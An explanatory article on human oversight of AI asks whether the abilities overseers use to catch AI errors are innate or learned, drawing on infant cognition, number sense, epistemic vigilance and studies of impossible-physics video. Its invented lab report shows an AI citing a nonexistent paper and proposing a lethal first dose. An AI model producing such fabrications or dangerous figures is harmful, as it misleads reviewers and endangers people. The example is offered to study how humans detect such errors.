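# Innate and Learned Abilities in Human Detection of AI Errors

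## What checking AI work involves, and what "innate" and "learned" mean

In human oversight of AI, a person called an overseer checks a system's output or actions and can reject or correct them. Examples include a radiologist who reviews the bleeds that a program flags on head scans and an editor who checks a chatbot's draft. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also stress that it fails easily, since overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes add errors of their own.

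How well checking works depends partly on the abilities people use to catch mistakes. Some of these appear in the first months of life, some come from everyday experience, and some take years of training. An employer can rely on the abilities every adult has but must recruit or train for the rest, and an ability that came from practice may be lost when the practice stops. Few studies test where an overseer's abilities came from. Developmental psychologists study infants who have never judged an AI's work, while oversight researchers study adults and rarely ask how they acquired their skills. Claims that connect the two literatures are therefore mostly inferences.

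### A report with five faults

Suppose that an AI system running a small laboratory writes up a week of tests on a new painkiller. The report reads smoothly, and it has five faults:

- In the video that goes with the methods section, a robot arm lowers a vial and the vial passes straight through the side of its metal rack.
- Twelve vials of 5 millilitres each add up, in the results table, to 600 millilitres. The right total is 60.
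- The report defends its method by citing a paper, complete with authors, journal and year, that does not exist.
- The dose it proposes for the first human volunteers is high enough to stop their breathing.
- Every vial that spoiled had stood near the window, so the report concludes that light spoiled them. The vials that did not spoil had stood near the window too.

The vial would startle almost anyone, because people expect that one solid thing cannot pass through another. This expectation is part of what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, a small set of early-emerging systems for representing such things as objects, number, places and agents. A rough sense of quantity may make the total of 600 look like too much for a dozen small vials, but the reader needs school arithmetic to arrive at 60. Nothing about the citation looks wrong, so a reader catches it by doubting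 the writer and then searching for the paper. Psychologists call the abilities behind that kind of doubt epistemic vigilance. The dose is a bare number of milligrams, which looks much like any other to someone who knows no pharmacology. Every observation in the passage about the window is true, but the reader has to see that the comparison is missing, which often means questioning a conclusion that already felt right. That takes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

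A pharmacologist who immediately spots the error in the dose may well miss the one in the citation, and a careful librarian may do the reverse. No experiment has tested readers on this report, so the match between faults and abilities rests on reasoning about what a reader needs to catch each fault.

### The steps of checking

Catching a fault involves noticing that something is off, finding what it is, judging how much it matters, and acting on it. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then return to monitoring. Within monitoring, they ask whether the relevant cue is available to the overseer, and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. The steps above are slightly finer than theirs because they separate noticing from finding. People can notice a fault without finding it. For example,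 a reader may feel sure that a total is off but blame the wrong row of the table.

The steps can fail independently. In the invented citation example, the problem is availability, because the report contains no evidence that the paper does not exist, however carefully someone reads it. In the lethal dose example, the problem may come at the last step. A junior technician may recognise the danger but have no power to stop the trial. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the conditions for intervening, along with a workable intervention in the time left.

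The vial is the oddest of the five. Noticing it takes no effort, but judging its importance is hard. It may be a cosmetic error by a video generator or a sign that no robot ever ran the test. Telling these apart takes knowledge of how the laboratory makes its videos, which no infant has. So people can notice a fault with an ability they have from infancy but need professional knowledge to judge it.

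### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, to measure how well someone checks. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score checking tasks in tests of how well people work with an AI assistant.

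A checker receives a mixture of faulty and sound work and accepts or rejects each piece. Rejecting a faulty piece is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a sound piece is a false alarm. The theory supposes that every piece leaves the checker with an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Sound work produces a bell-shaped spread of impressions, and faulty work produces a similar spread centred higher up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the point on the scale beyond which the checker rejects. If H is the share of faulty pieces rejected and F the share of sound pieces rejected, then

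$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.8 is about 0.84). A positive c means that the checker wants a good deal of evidence before rejecting anything, and a negative c means that a slight suspicion is enough.

Now let two checkers each read 100 faulty reports and 100 sound ones.

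| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (faulty reports rejected) | 80 | 80 |
| Misses (faulty reports accepted) | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms (sound reports rejected) | 10 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 0.84 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | −0.42 |

A and B catch the same number of faults, but B does so by also rejecting half of the sound work, and it is much worse at telling faulty work from sound work. Overall accuracy can also mislead. A third checker with 90 hits and 20 false alarms matches A in both overall accuracy (85% of reports judged correctly) and d′ (2.12). The two differ only in their criterion, and the third checker's, at −0.22, leans towards rejection.

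*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this, although its overseers were five language models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about the checks behind it. The hit rate barely changed, from 99.3% with no detail to 100% with the most, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The experiment did not test whether people would shift in the same way, but it shows why a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

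The best criterion depends on what each of the four outcomes is worth. If a miss may kill a volunteer and a false alarm causes an hour's delay, whoever checks the dose should reject it on slight suspicion, even though checkers tend to reject less readily when faults are rare.

### What "innate" could mean

"Innate" is hard to define, even though it sounds clear to say that noticing the vial draws on something innate and noticing the dose on something learned. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidate definitions and found problems with all of them.

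The dictionary sense of "innate" is "present at birth", which is probably the weakest sense. Babies learn in the womb, so a newborn's preference may be learned. Much of the sexual and parental behaviour that people call innate appears only in adulthood.

A more serious proposal, called developmental robustness, is that a trait is innate if it develops in much the same way across a wide range of environments. The philosopher André Ariew's version uses the biologist C. H. Waddington's term canalization, which means that development follows the same course despite disturbances. It is hard to say which disturbances count. Mameli and Bateson point out that a baby's limbs grow normally however much television the mother watches during pregnancy, but abnormally if she takes thalidomide, so whether the limbs are innate depends on which variation one considers. The same problem arises for behaviour.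 In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends little on hearing other males but a good deal on how females respond to it.

Robust traits can also be learned. Stephen Stich's example, from the same entry, is the belief that water quenches thirst, which people acquire practically everywhere, always from experience. This objection matters a great deal for overseers, because much of what they know about the world is both robust and learned.

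On Richard Samuels's account, known as primitivism, a mental trait is innate if psychology cannot explain how a person came to have it. Biology may explain the trait, but learning, perception and inference do not. Samuels adds that the trait must arise in normal development, since otherwise some effects of brain damage would count as innate, such as the delusion that an impostor has replaced one's spouse. Carruthers reviews objections to this account in *Innateness in Mind*. Depression among adolescents is common and often has no psychological explanation, yet nobody calls it innate. It is also hard to draw a principled line between psychological explanations and other kinds.

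In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie returns to the platitude that others tried to improve on, that innate means not learned. Learning here is any process that takes in information from the environment and works on it according to rules. Delusions caused by brain damage aren't learned either, but Ritchie argues that they are not a problem for this view, because nobody in the debate over the mind's origins had proposed them as part of our starting equipment. Carruthers uses "innate" in the same way. Both sides of the debate accept that some learning machinery is built in, since something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks do not. They disagree about whether that machinery consists of a few general systems or many specialised ones. Many abilities will therefore count as learned, even though people acquire them using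 innate machinery.

### Why critics distrust the word

Beyond the ambiguity of "innate", Mameli and Bateson complain mainly that writers show a trait has one property associated with innateness and then assume it has another, when traits often have one without the other. Mallard ducklings hatch ready to recognise the call of their own species, but they do it better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. Snatching fish from the water is typical of ospreys, and natural selection may well have favoured it, but each bird needs long practice to do it. The human smile reliably appears in the fifth or sixth week, and culture then reshapes it. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* singles out one such chain of reasoning as highly unreliable, the one that runs from "adaptation" to "innate" to "does not depend on learning".

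Scientific training seems to offer little protection against calling a trait innate because of a single feature. In a survey by Joshua Knobe and Samuels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a bird's song innate because of one feature, such as its being typical of the species, though the sample of scientists was fairly small. Khalidi (2023), in *Innateness*, defends the concept against its critics and argues that the properties associated with it form a cluster held together by causal links. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, leaves the matter open, arguing that one can ask what is innate without a settled definition, much as one can ask what people know without a theory of knowledge.

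This warning matters more for oversight than how the argument is resolved. Even if infants do expect the vial to stay outside the rack, it does not follow that a tired overseer will notice the vial in the sixth hour of video, that training could not sharpen the ability, or that the ability would survive years of disuse. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Carruthers, who firmly believes in innate mental structure, makes the related point that it is a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable".

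It makes sense to define "innate" as "not acquired by learning" and to treat the other properties as evidence of innateness. Carruthers relies on three kinds of evidence, preferably in combination: natural selection would plausibly have favoured the ability, people everywhere have it, and it emerges in infancy with little or no opportunity to learn. Biologists can run a stronger test by raising an animal without the relevant experience and seeing whether the ability develops anyway. Researchers cannot do this to children, so this kind of evidence about human abilities has to come from other species.

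### Sorting an overseer's abilities

An early-emerging ability is one that infants or young children show before anyone teaches it to them. The evidence comes from experiments with infants, and it is stronger when the ability also appears across cultures and in animals reared under controlled conditions. Early emergence makes an ability a candidate for being innate but does not prove that it is.

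Everyday knowledge is what nearly all adults in a society have learned from ordinary life without formal training, such as that ice melts in a warm room or that a shop receipt should not total a million pounds. Infants lack it, and much of it varies with how people live. Universality alone does not distinguish it from an early-emerging ability, as the belief about water and thirst shows. Telling them apart requires looking at when children acquire the knowledge or ability and what they had experienced by then.

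Trained expertise is skill in one field, acquired through instruction, practice and feedback. The best evidence for it comes from comparing trained and untrained people on the same errors, or the same people before and after training. A gap between professionals and the public is suggestive, but people who enter a profession may already have differed from the public before training.

Most abilities mix innate and learned elements. Reading requires intense training, as Mameli and Bateson note, and no child picks it up merely by growing up near books. But writing is only about five thousand years old, far too recent for the brain to have evolved circuits specifically for it, so learning to read reuses parts of the visual system that already recognised shapes and objects. A proofreader who immediately spots a misspelt word is therefore using trained expertise that relies on much older abilities.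 The psychologist Susan Carey's theory of number, which Cain summarises, also combines the two. A core system represents quantities early in life, but the concept of an integer goes beyond that system and has to be learned. The mixture can be hard to analyse even where everyone agrees that experience plays a part. Ritchie's example is face recognition, where researchers still argue over whether a region of the visual cortex specialises in faces or in any category of things that a person has looked at often enough.

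The labels "innate" and "learned" therefore fit the parts of a check better than the whole check. When a reader questions the 600 millilitres, their unease may come from a sense of quantity that infants share. They may know how little a small vial holds from years of handling kitchen containers and medicine bottles, and they may work out the correct figure using what they learned at school.

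## Noticing impossible objects, events and quantities

Adults do not need to be taught that a vial cannot pass through the side of a metal rack. Infants a few months old seem to expect the same of solid objects in general. Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists infer it from how long they look at an event.

### Measuring what infants expect

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated research on early thinking for much of the twentieth century, observed that infants under eight or nine months usually do not search for an object they have just seen hidden. He concluded that they cannot yet represent an object that is out of sight. But a baby might also fail to search because reaching and uncovering are difficult, so psychologists wanted a test that required neither. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces how they developed violation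 of expectation, a method in which researchers infer what an infant expects from its surprise at an impossible event.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues tried the method on infants aged five and a half months. The experiment had four steps:

1. The infant watched a screen swing through a half circle, like a drawbridge, again and again until the infant lost interest.
2. The experimenters put a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it.
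3. The infant then saw two events. In the possible event, the screen stopped after 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though nothing were in the way.
4. The experimenters compared how long the infant looked at each event.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event. A preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the possible event, because the impossible one repeated the full swing they had already grown tired of. A preference for big swings does not explain the result either, because the difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path or absent. Baillargeon later found the same effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in the infants who lost interest quickly in the first step. To be surprised, an infant must keep representing the hidden box and expect it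 to stop the screen. The experiment therefore bears on both object permanence (things go on existing when out of sight) and solidity (one solid thing cannot pass through another).

A later experiment by Baillargeon and Graber showed that an explanation can remove the surprise. A tall toy rabbit moved behind a screen that had a window in its upper half and came out the other side without appearing in the window. Infants looked at this longer than at a short rabbit making the same trip. But infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally long at both events, presumably because a second rabbit would account for what they saw. Similarly, an overseer who assumes that the laboratory's video is only an illustrative animation has an explanation for the vial and may stop being bothered by it, though no experiment has tested this.

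Margoni and colleagues defend the method and admit that their review is not neutral. They accept that longer looking has other possible causes, such as a preference for familiar sights or a quirk of perception, and that each experiment needs controls to rule these out. They also acknowledge that researchers who find an expectation at some age can usually infer little about how infants came to have it.

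### Six systems of core knowledge

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) combines such experiments with research on children, adults and other animals to argue for six early-emerging systems that represent objects, places, number, the forms of things, agents, and social beings. In her account, these systems are automatic and unconscious, and lie between perception and explicit concepts and beliefs. They guide children's learning and keep working throughout life.

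If Spelke is right about this last point, adult overseers still have the systems that made the infants stare at the screen, and use them without deciding to. The object system would cover the vial. The agent system might help someone who watches a robot at work. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds a shape that jumped over a barrier to reach another shape. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the shape made the same needless jump than when it took the straight path. An overseer who notices a robot arm's pointless detour may be relying on the same expectation. This is an inference, since no study has linked the infant experiments to the work of overseers.

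### Where the expectations come from

An ability that appears at four months may be innate, but infants can learn a good deal in four months. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, praise Spelke's collection of evidence but reject her main theoretical assumption, that core knowledge is simply the innate product of cognitive evolution. They object that this assumption leaves out development, and so doesn't explain how core knowledge systems come to exist in a particular baby. They also point out that Spelke's précis of her book never defines "learning", a serious gap in a theory about what infants have not learned. Spelke replied that the book does define it, but conceded that the definition was flawed and offered a corrected one.

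The definition of learning matters because experience begins before sight. In *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that waves of activity crossing the retinas of young mice before their eyes open prepare the visual system to detect motion. The mice have not learned anything from these waves on Ritchie's definition, in which learning takes in information from the environment, but they have on a broader definition.

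Experiments on newly hatched chicks give clearer evidence about whether object permanence is learned, because researchers can control everything a chick sees. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and these chicks still succeeded on tests of object permanence. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which an object jumped from one place to another while out of view, and never saw a hidden object behave normally. They too acted as though hidden objects stay where they are. This is strong evidence that chicks do not need to see objects disappear and return to expect them to persist. However, the result does not transfer directly to human infants, who develop far more slowly than chicks, which can walk and feed themselves within hours of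 hatching.

However, some computer models have learned what to expect of objects from data alone. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, was built without the idea of a persisting object. It learns by predicting the hidden parts of ordinary videos, as a compressed description rather than individual pixels. Researchers can give it a kind of violation-of-expectation test by counting a large prediction error as surprise. One version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys, a set of computer-made videos of possible and impossible events, according to *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025).

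This shows that a learner can pick up such expectations from video, at least for simple scenes, but not whether infants do so. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison fairer by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. On the harder IntPhys 2 videos, this model scored 50%, no better than guessing. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online instructional videos scored 54%, and one trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, so neither the quantity nor the kind of video made much difference.

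Su and colleagues suggest that children may also learn from their own movements, which the videos do not record, and note that 472 hours is a small part of what a child sees. Another problem with the comparison is that the recordings began when the children were six months old, and younger infants already looked longer at Baillargeon's impossible screen. If infants learn object permanence from what they see, they must learn most of it before six months, from blurrier images than those in the recordings.

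The chick results make it more likely than not that some of this expectation develops without relevant visual experience. The dispute matters less to an employer choosing overseers than to psychologists, because practically every adult has the expectation, whether it is innate or learned, and nobody needs training in it.

### People and models on the same impossible videos

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because models had nearly mastered its predecessor. Its 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, test four expectations: permanence, solidity, continuity (objects move along unbroken paths) and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

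The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course, and carrying straight on is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should carry straight on, and a sudden change of course is impossible. Each motion is therefore possible in one scene and impossible in the other, so a viewer or a model cannot succeed by looking at the motion alone.

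Human raters first watched ten videos in which everything behaved normally. The researchers told them that some later videos might contain errors, without saying what kind. Three people rated each video's plausibility on a four-point scale, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Nobody rated more than 96 videos. People were right on 96.4% of the main set and on 92.4% of a harder set whose answers the researchers withheld. On solidity, the expectation that the vial violates, they scored about 96% with a fixed camera and 95% with a moving one. The best model, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5% overall. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%, although the researchers reported each model's best result over several runs.

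The human figure flatters a lone overseer somewhat, because it comes from panels of three. If each rater is right with probability *p* and the raters err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

and this equals 0.964 when *p* is about 0.89. Raters probably tend to stumble over the same difficult videos, in which case a single rater does better than that. So one person working alone would be right somewhere between 89% and 96% of the time, under good conditions: short sessions, a warning that errors might occur, and a great many errors to find. Half of the main videos were impossible. An overseer who sees one impossible event a month has a harder job.

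The models' scores from 2025 are also out of date. In June 2026 Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, reached 93.3% on IntPhys 2 with a method that involves no training on video or physics. They used four existing image encoders, programs that turn a still picture into a long list of numbers. A video becomes a series of such lists, which one can picture as a path through a space with many dimensions. When events unfold normally the path tends to be smooth, and when something impossible happens it tends to jerk or bend. If $v_t$ is the step from one frame to the next, the bend at that point is the angle

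$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

and the method also measures changes in the length of the steps, their acceleration, and how badly a simple linear prediction misses the next point.

The 93.3% isn't directly comparable to the human 96.4%, because GEOPHYS picked the impossible video from each matched pair, while people judged videos one at a time. An overseer rarely has a correct version to compare against. When Internò and colleagues scored the videos without relying on the pairs, their best combination reached an area under the curve of 82%, meaning that a randomly chosen impossible video scored higher than a randomly chosen possible one 82% of the time.

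The four individual encoders were also weak, scoring 59% to 62% on the matched pairs. A majority vote reached 77.5%. The 93.3% came from a rule that uses whichever encoder gives the strongest signal on each pair. If the encoders' errors were independent, at least one encoder would be right on about 98% of pairs, so to reach 93.3% the rule would have to pick a correct encoder nearly every time there was one.

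Internò and colleagues say that their method does not represent physics, and two of its weaknesses show how it differs from a human viewer. First, it cannot tell a reversed video from the original, because both trace the same path in opposite directions, whereas a person notices at once when a smashed cup reassembles itself. Second, in recordings from 16 adults, a brain signal that tracks the number of objects in mind persisted while the objects were behind a screen, but the corresponding signal from the image encoder fell almost to zero. The encoder's signal began to differ between possible and impossible videos only once the objects reappeared.

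Developers can also use such a method to filter a video generator's output. Internò and colleagues had a generator make 16 candidate videos for each scene and kept the one with the smoothest path, which raised the generator's score on a test of physical realism from 50.0 to 64.5. If developers adopt filters like this, more of the faults that overseers see will be ones the filters missed.

### Glitches in AI-generated video

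IntPhys 2 puts one deliberate violation into an otherwise orderly scene, but faults in AI-generated video are messier. For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected 12,718 videos from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and had ordinary viewers and experts examine them.

The ordinary viewers were 16 people without relevant training, who made more than 12,000 judgements. They saw equal numbers of real and generated clips and judged whether each looked physically realistic. All the generated clips in this part of the study had clear glitches. Zhang and colleagues scored the viewers with Youden's *J*, which in this case is the share of real clips a viewer calls realistic (the hit rate) minus the share of glitchy clips they call realistic (the false-alarm rate). A viewer who guesses scores zero, and a perfect viewer scores 100%.

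Human viewers scored between 25% and 37% on scenes filmed from outside, depending on the generator, and between 48% and 62% on scenes from a first-person viewpoint. The best AI critics scored 19% on the outside views and 10% on the first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the outside-view videos with clearly visible glitches and 90.1% of the first-person ones. Giving the models more frames or more time to reason hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' visual systems fail to register brief details, in which case reasoning could not recover them.

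People did much better than the models, but *J* scores of 25% to 37% are low. For example, a viewer who rejects half of the glitchy clips and a fifth of the real ones scores 30%. The scores may be low partly because viewers were instructed to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, which encourages a strict criterion for reporting glitches. Even so, near-perfect scores on IntPhys 2 poorly predict how well an untrained person will spot errors in the output of a real video generator.

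Viewers' success also depended on the kind of physics. In the outside views, they did best with rigid and deformable solids and less well with optics and heat. This pattern fits Spelke's account, since the object knowledge that infants show would help most with solid things. It fits other explanations equally well, because a wrong shadow is harder to see than a cup that melts into a table, and most people have had far more practice with solid objects than with judging shadows.

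Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 experts with science or engineering degrees and gave them six training sessions. Two experts annotated each video, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They recorded when each glitch occurred, to a tenth of a second, what type it was, and which physical behaviour it violated. They found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the outside-view videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. In one video, a piece of ice grew larger as it melted and sprayed water for no reason. The experts identified both faults, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a shadow artefact that did not exist. Untrained people can often notice that a video is wrong, but developers need the experts' more detailed annotations to repair the generator.

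These comparisons favour people because every glitch in the study is one that some person could see. A model might detect violations that people miss, such as a ball that falls 5% too slowly, but it would get no credit for them on a test built from human annotations.

### What people fail to notice

People are much worse at noticing a change that happens behind something. In the first IntPhys study, reported in *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) paid 540 people a dollar each to rate 40 short videos. Participants were told that some videos showed impossible events, but not which ones. The table shows the share of wrong judgements.

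| What the impossible videos violated | Change in plain view | Change behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence (an object appears or vanishes) | 18% | 30% |
| Shape constancy (an object changes shape) | 22% | 30% |
| Continuity (an object's path breaks) | 28% | 47% |

People did barely better than chance at noticing when an object's path was broken behind a screen. In the hardest videos, an object vanished behind one screen and reappeared from behind the next, so the scene began and ended with the same number of objects. Riochet and colleagues think that participants compared the beginning with the end and missed what happened in between. Someone who checks a robot's work by comparing photographs taken before and after would miss what happened in between for the same reason.

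People made errors on 18% of the permanence videos even when the change happened in plain view, which is more surprising. No scene had more than three objects, and most people can follow that many at once. Participants finished in about seven minutes, so haste may explain some of the errors. The contrast with IntPhys 2 has several possible causes, including the panels of three, the more realistic scenes and the ten practice videos, and no experiment has separated them. People can have an expectation and still miss a violation of it, because they also have to be looking at the right object and remember where it was.

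Adults also hold some mistaken beliefs about how things move. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat. The ball travels in a straight line, but many students drew a curve, as if the tube had given the ball a lasting tendency to turn. An overseer with this belief could reject a correct diagram and approve a wrong one.

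Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories in the presence and absence of motion*, found that people who chose the wrong path from still drawings tended to recognise the straight path as the natural one when they saw the ball moving. The knowledge that guides perception seems partly separate from the beliefs people use to reason about a diagram. This suggests that checking tools should show simulated motion as a moving picture where possible, since a still image or a written description may call up the wrong beliefs.

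These abilities don't help with much of what AI systems produce, because programs, contracts and medical summaries contain no solid objects to watch. If the laboratory's report had only stated that the arm lowered the vial through the side of the rack, a reader would have to understand the sentence and picture the scene before noticing anything wrong, and it is easy to read a fluent sentence without picturing anything.

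### Comparing amounts at a glance

Core knowledge also includes an approximate number sense, which lets people tell without counting which of two groups of dots is larger, as long as the ratio between them is large enough. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Infants also seem able to use this sense for rough sums. McCrink and Wynn (2004), in *Large-number addition and subtraction by 9-month-old infants*, showed nine-month-olds five objects going behind a screen, followed by five more. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal five objects than when it revealed ten.

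The usual model of this sense resembles signal detection theory. A set of *n* things leaves an impression that varies around *n*, and the spread of the impression grows in proportion to *n*. The constant of proportion, *w*, is called the Weber fraction, and a smaller *w* means a sharper sense of number. When someone compares two sets of sizes *a* and *b*, the difference between the two impressions has an average of *a* − *b* and a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The person chooses wrongly whenever chance variation makes the smaller set seem the larger. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

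$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|a-b|}{w\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion, and so reverses the *z* in the formula for sensitivity.

Suppose a robot has moved a tray of vials, and an overseer compares photographs from before and after to see which shows more. Suppose also that the overseer's *w* is 0.15, a plausible value for an adult. If one photograph shows 130 vials and the other 100, the fraction in the formula is 30 divided by 24.6, or about 1.22, and the overseer chooses correctly about 89% of the time. If they show 102 and 100, the fraction is about 0.09 and the overseer is right about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Only the ratio matters, so 13 against 10 is as easy as 130 against 100. With very small sets, people can keep track of each object separately, so one vial missing from a group of three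 is obvious. When one vial is missing from a group of forty, the formula predicts that the overseer will choose correctly 55% of the time.

The approximate number sense is a good example of an ability that appears in infancy and improves with experience, whatever its origin. Piazza, Pica and colleagues (2013), in *Education enhances the acuity of the nonverbal approximate number system*, studied the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, only some of whom have been to school. Those with schooling compared sets of dots more precisely.

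### Why a written total is different

To catch the error in the painkiller report's total of 600 millilitres, a reader has to have learned what the digits stand for, how much a millilitre is, and roughly how much a small vial holds. The approximate number sense would let anybody see the difference between two heaps of vials if one were ten times the size of the other. But the reader of the report sees only digits, and on the page 600 differs from 60 by a single zero.

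Once a reader has that knowledge, the sense of quantity can help. A reader who pictures twelve small vials, and then pictures 600 millilitres as a large bottle of water, can compare the two amounts and easily see that they don't match. Recognising that the total is absurd therefore depends on learned facts, even if the reader makes the final comparison using an ability that emerges early in life.

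This also determines which wrong totals a reader will catch without doing the sum. If the report had given 62 millilitres, only arithmetic would have shown the error, because that amount is too close to the correct one for a reader to tell them apart by imagining them. If the table had listed the radioactivity of the vials in becquerels, a unit most people have never used, a figure ten times too large would have looked as reasonable as the right one.

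## Judging whether a source is honest and competent

To catch the invented citation in the painkiller report, a reader has to suspect that the writer may not know, or may not care, whether the paper exists. A sense of objects or amounts doesn't help with this. People form such suspicions about each other all the time, and researchers disagree about whether they evolved to do so or learn it.

### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

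Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. People gain much from what others tell them, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and some speakers benefit most by misleading. Since people still communicate constantly, listeners must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues conclude that vigilance probably evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

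Some of these mechanisms assess the speaker. A reliable speaker must be competent (she has genuine information) and benevolent (she intends to share it). A person can be reliable in one situation and not in another. For example, someone who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints may be less so when she is selling one. Judging each speaker on each topic takes effort, so people often use general impressions, which they form very quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (a correlation of 0.73), though this agreement does not show that the ratings were accurate.

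Other mechanisms assess the claim itself by comparing it with what the listener already believes. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, but Sperber and colleagues suggest that understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind, so the listener can notice with little extra effort whether the claim conflicts with them. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil.

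This account explains why the lethal dose alarms a pharmacologist but not a layperson, who has no beliefs about doses. The invented paper doesn't contradict anything either of them believes, because nobody knows every paper that exists.

### How children choose whom to believe

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two adults, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. Both adults then named objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified which adult was reliable or unreliable preferred the accurate adult's names for the new objects.

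Judging honesty seems to take longer to develop. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. But children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until they were four. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie from someone who meant to deceive them, and they got better at this over the next two years.

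Three-year-olds find it especially hard to doubt what someone tells them in words. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled them about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow on it. All the children searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard the false statement went on believing it.

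The evidence for children under three is mixed. According to *The development of social learning*, a review, eight-month-olds looked longer at places where a reliable face had looked than at places indicated by a face that was right one time in four. In *Knowing How You Know*, toddlers learned new words from a speaker who had named familiar things correctly, but not from one who had named them wrongly. Both results could come from simple association, without any judgement about the face or speaker. For example, a child who hears someone call an apple a car may just stop listening.

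Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, ran a stricter test in three experiments with 139 children. On a screen, two women each named a baby, a car, an apple and a dog, and one of them got every name wrong. Each woman then used the made-up word "toma" for a different toy. The researchers asked each child to find the toma, and recorded where the child looked and which toy the child picked. Every child had met both women, so the strangeness of hearing wrong names could not explain a preference for one woman's toma. Five-year-olds favoured the accurate woman's toy. Two-year-olds showed no preference, even in their eye movements, although they could learn new words in a similar task that did not require them to judge reliability.

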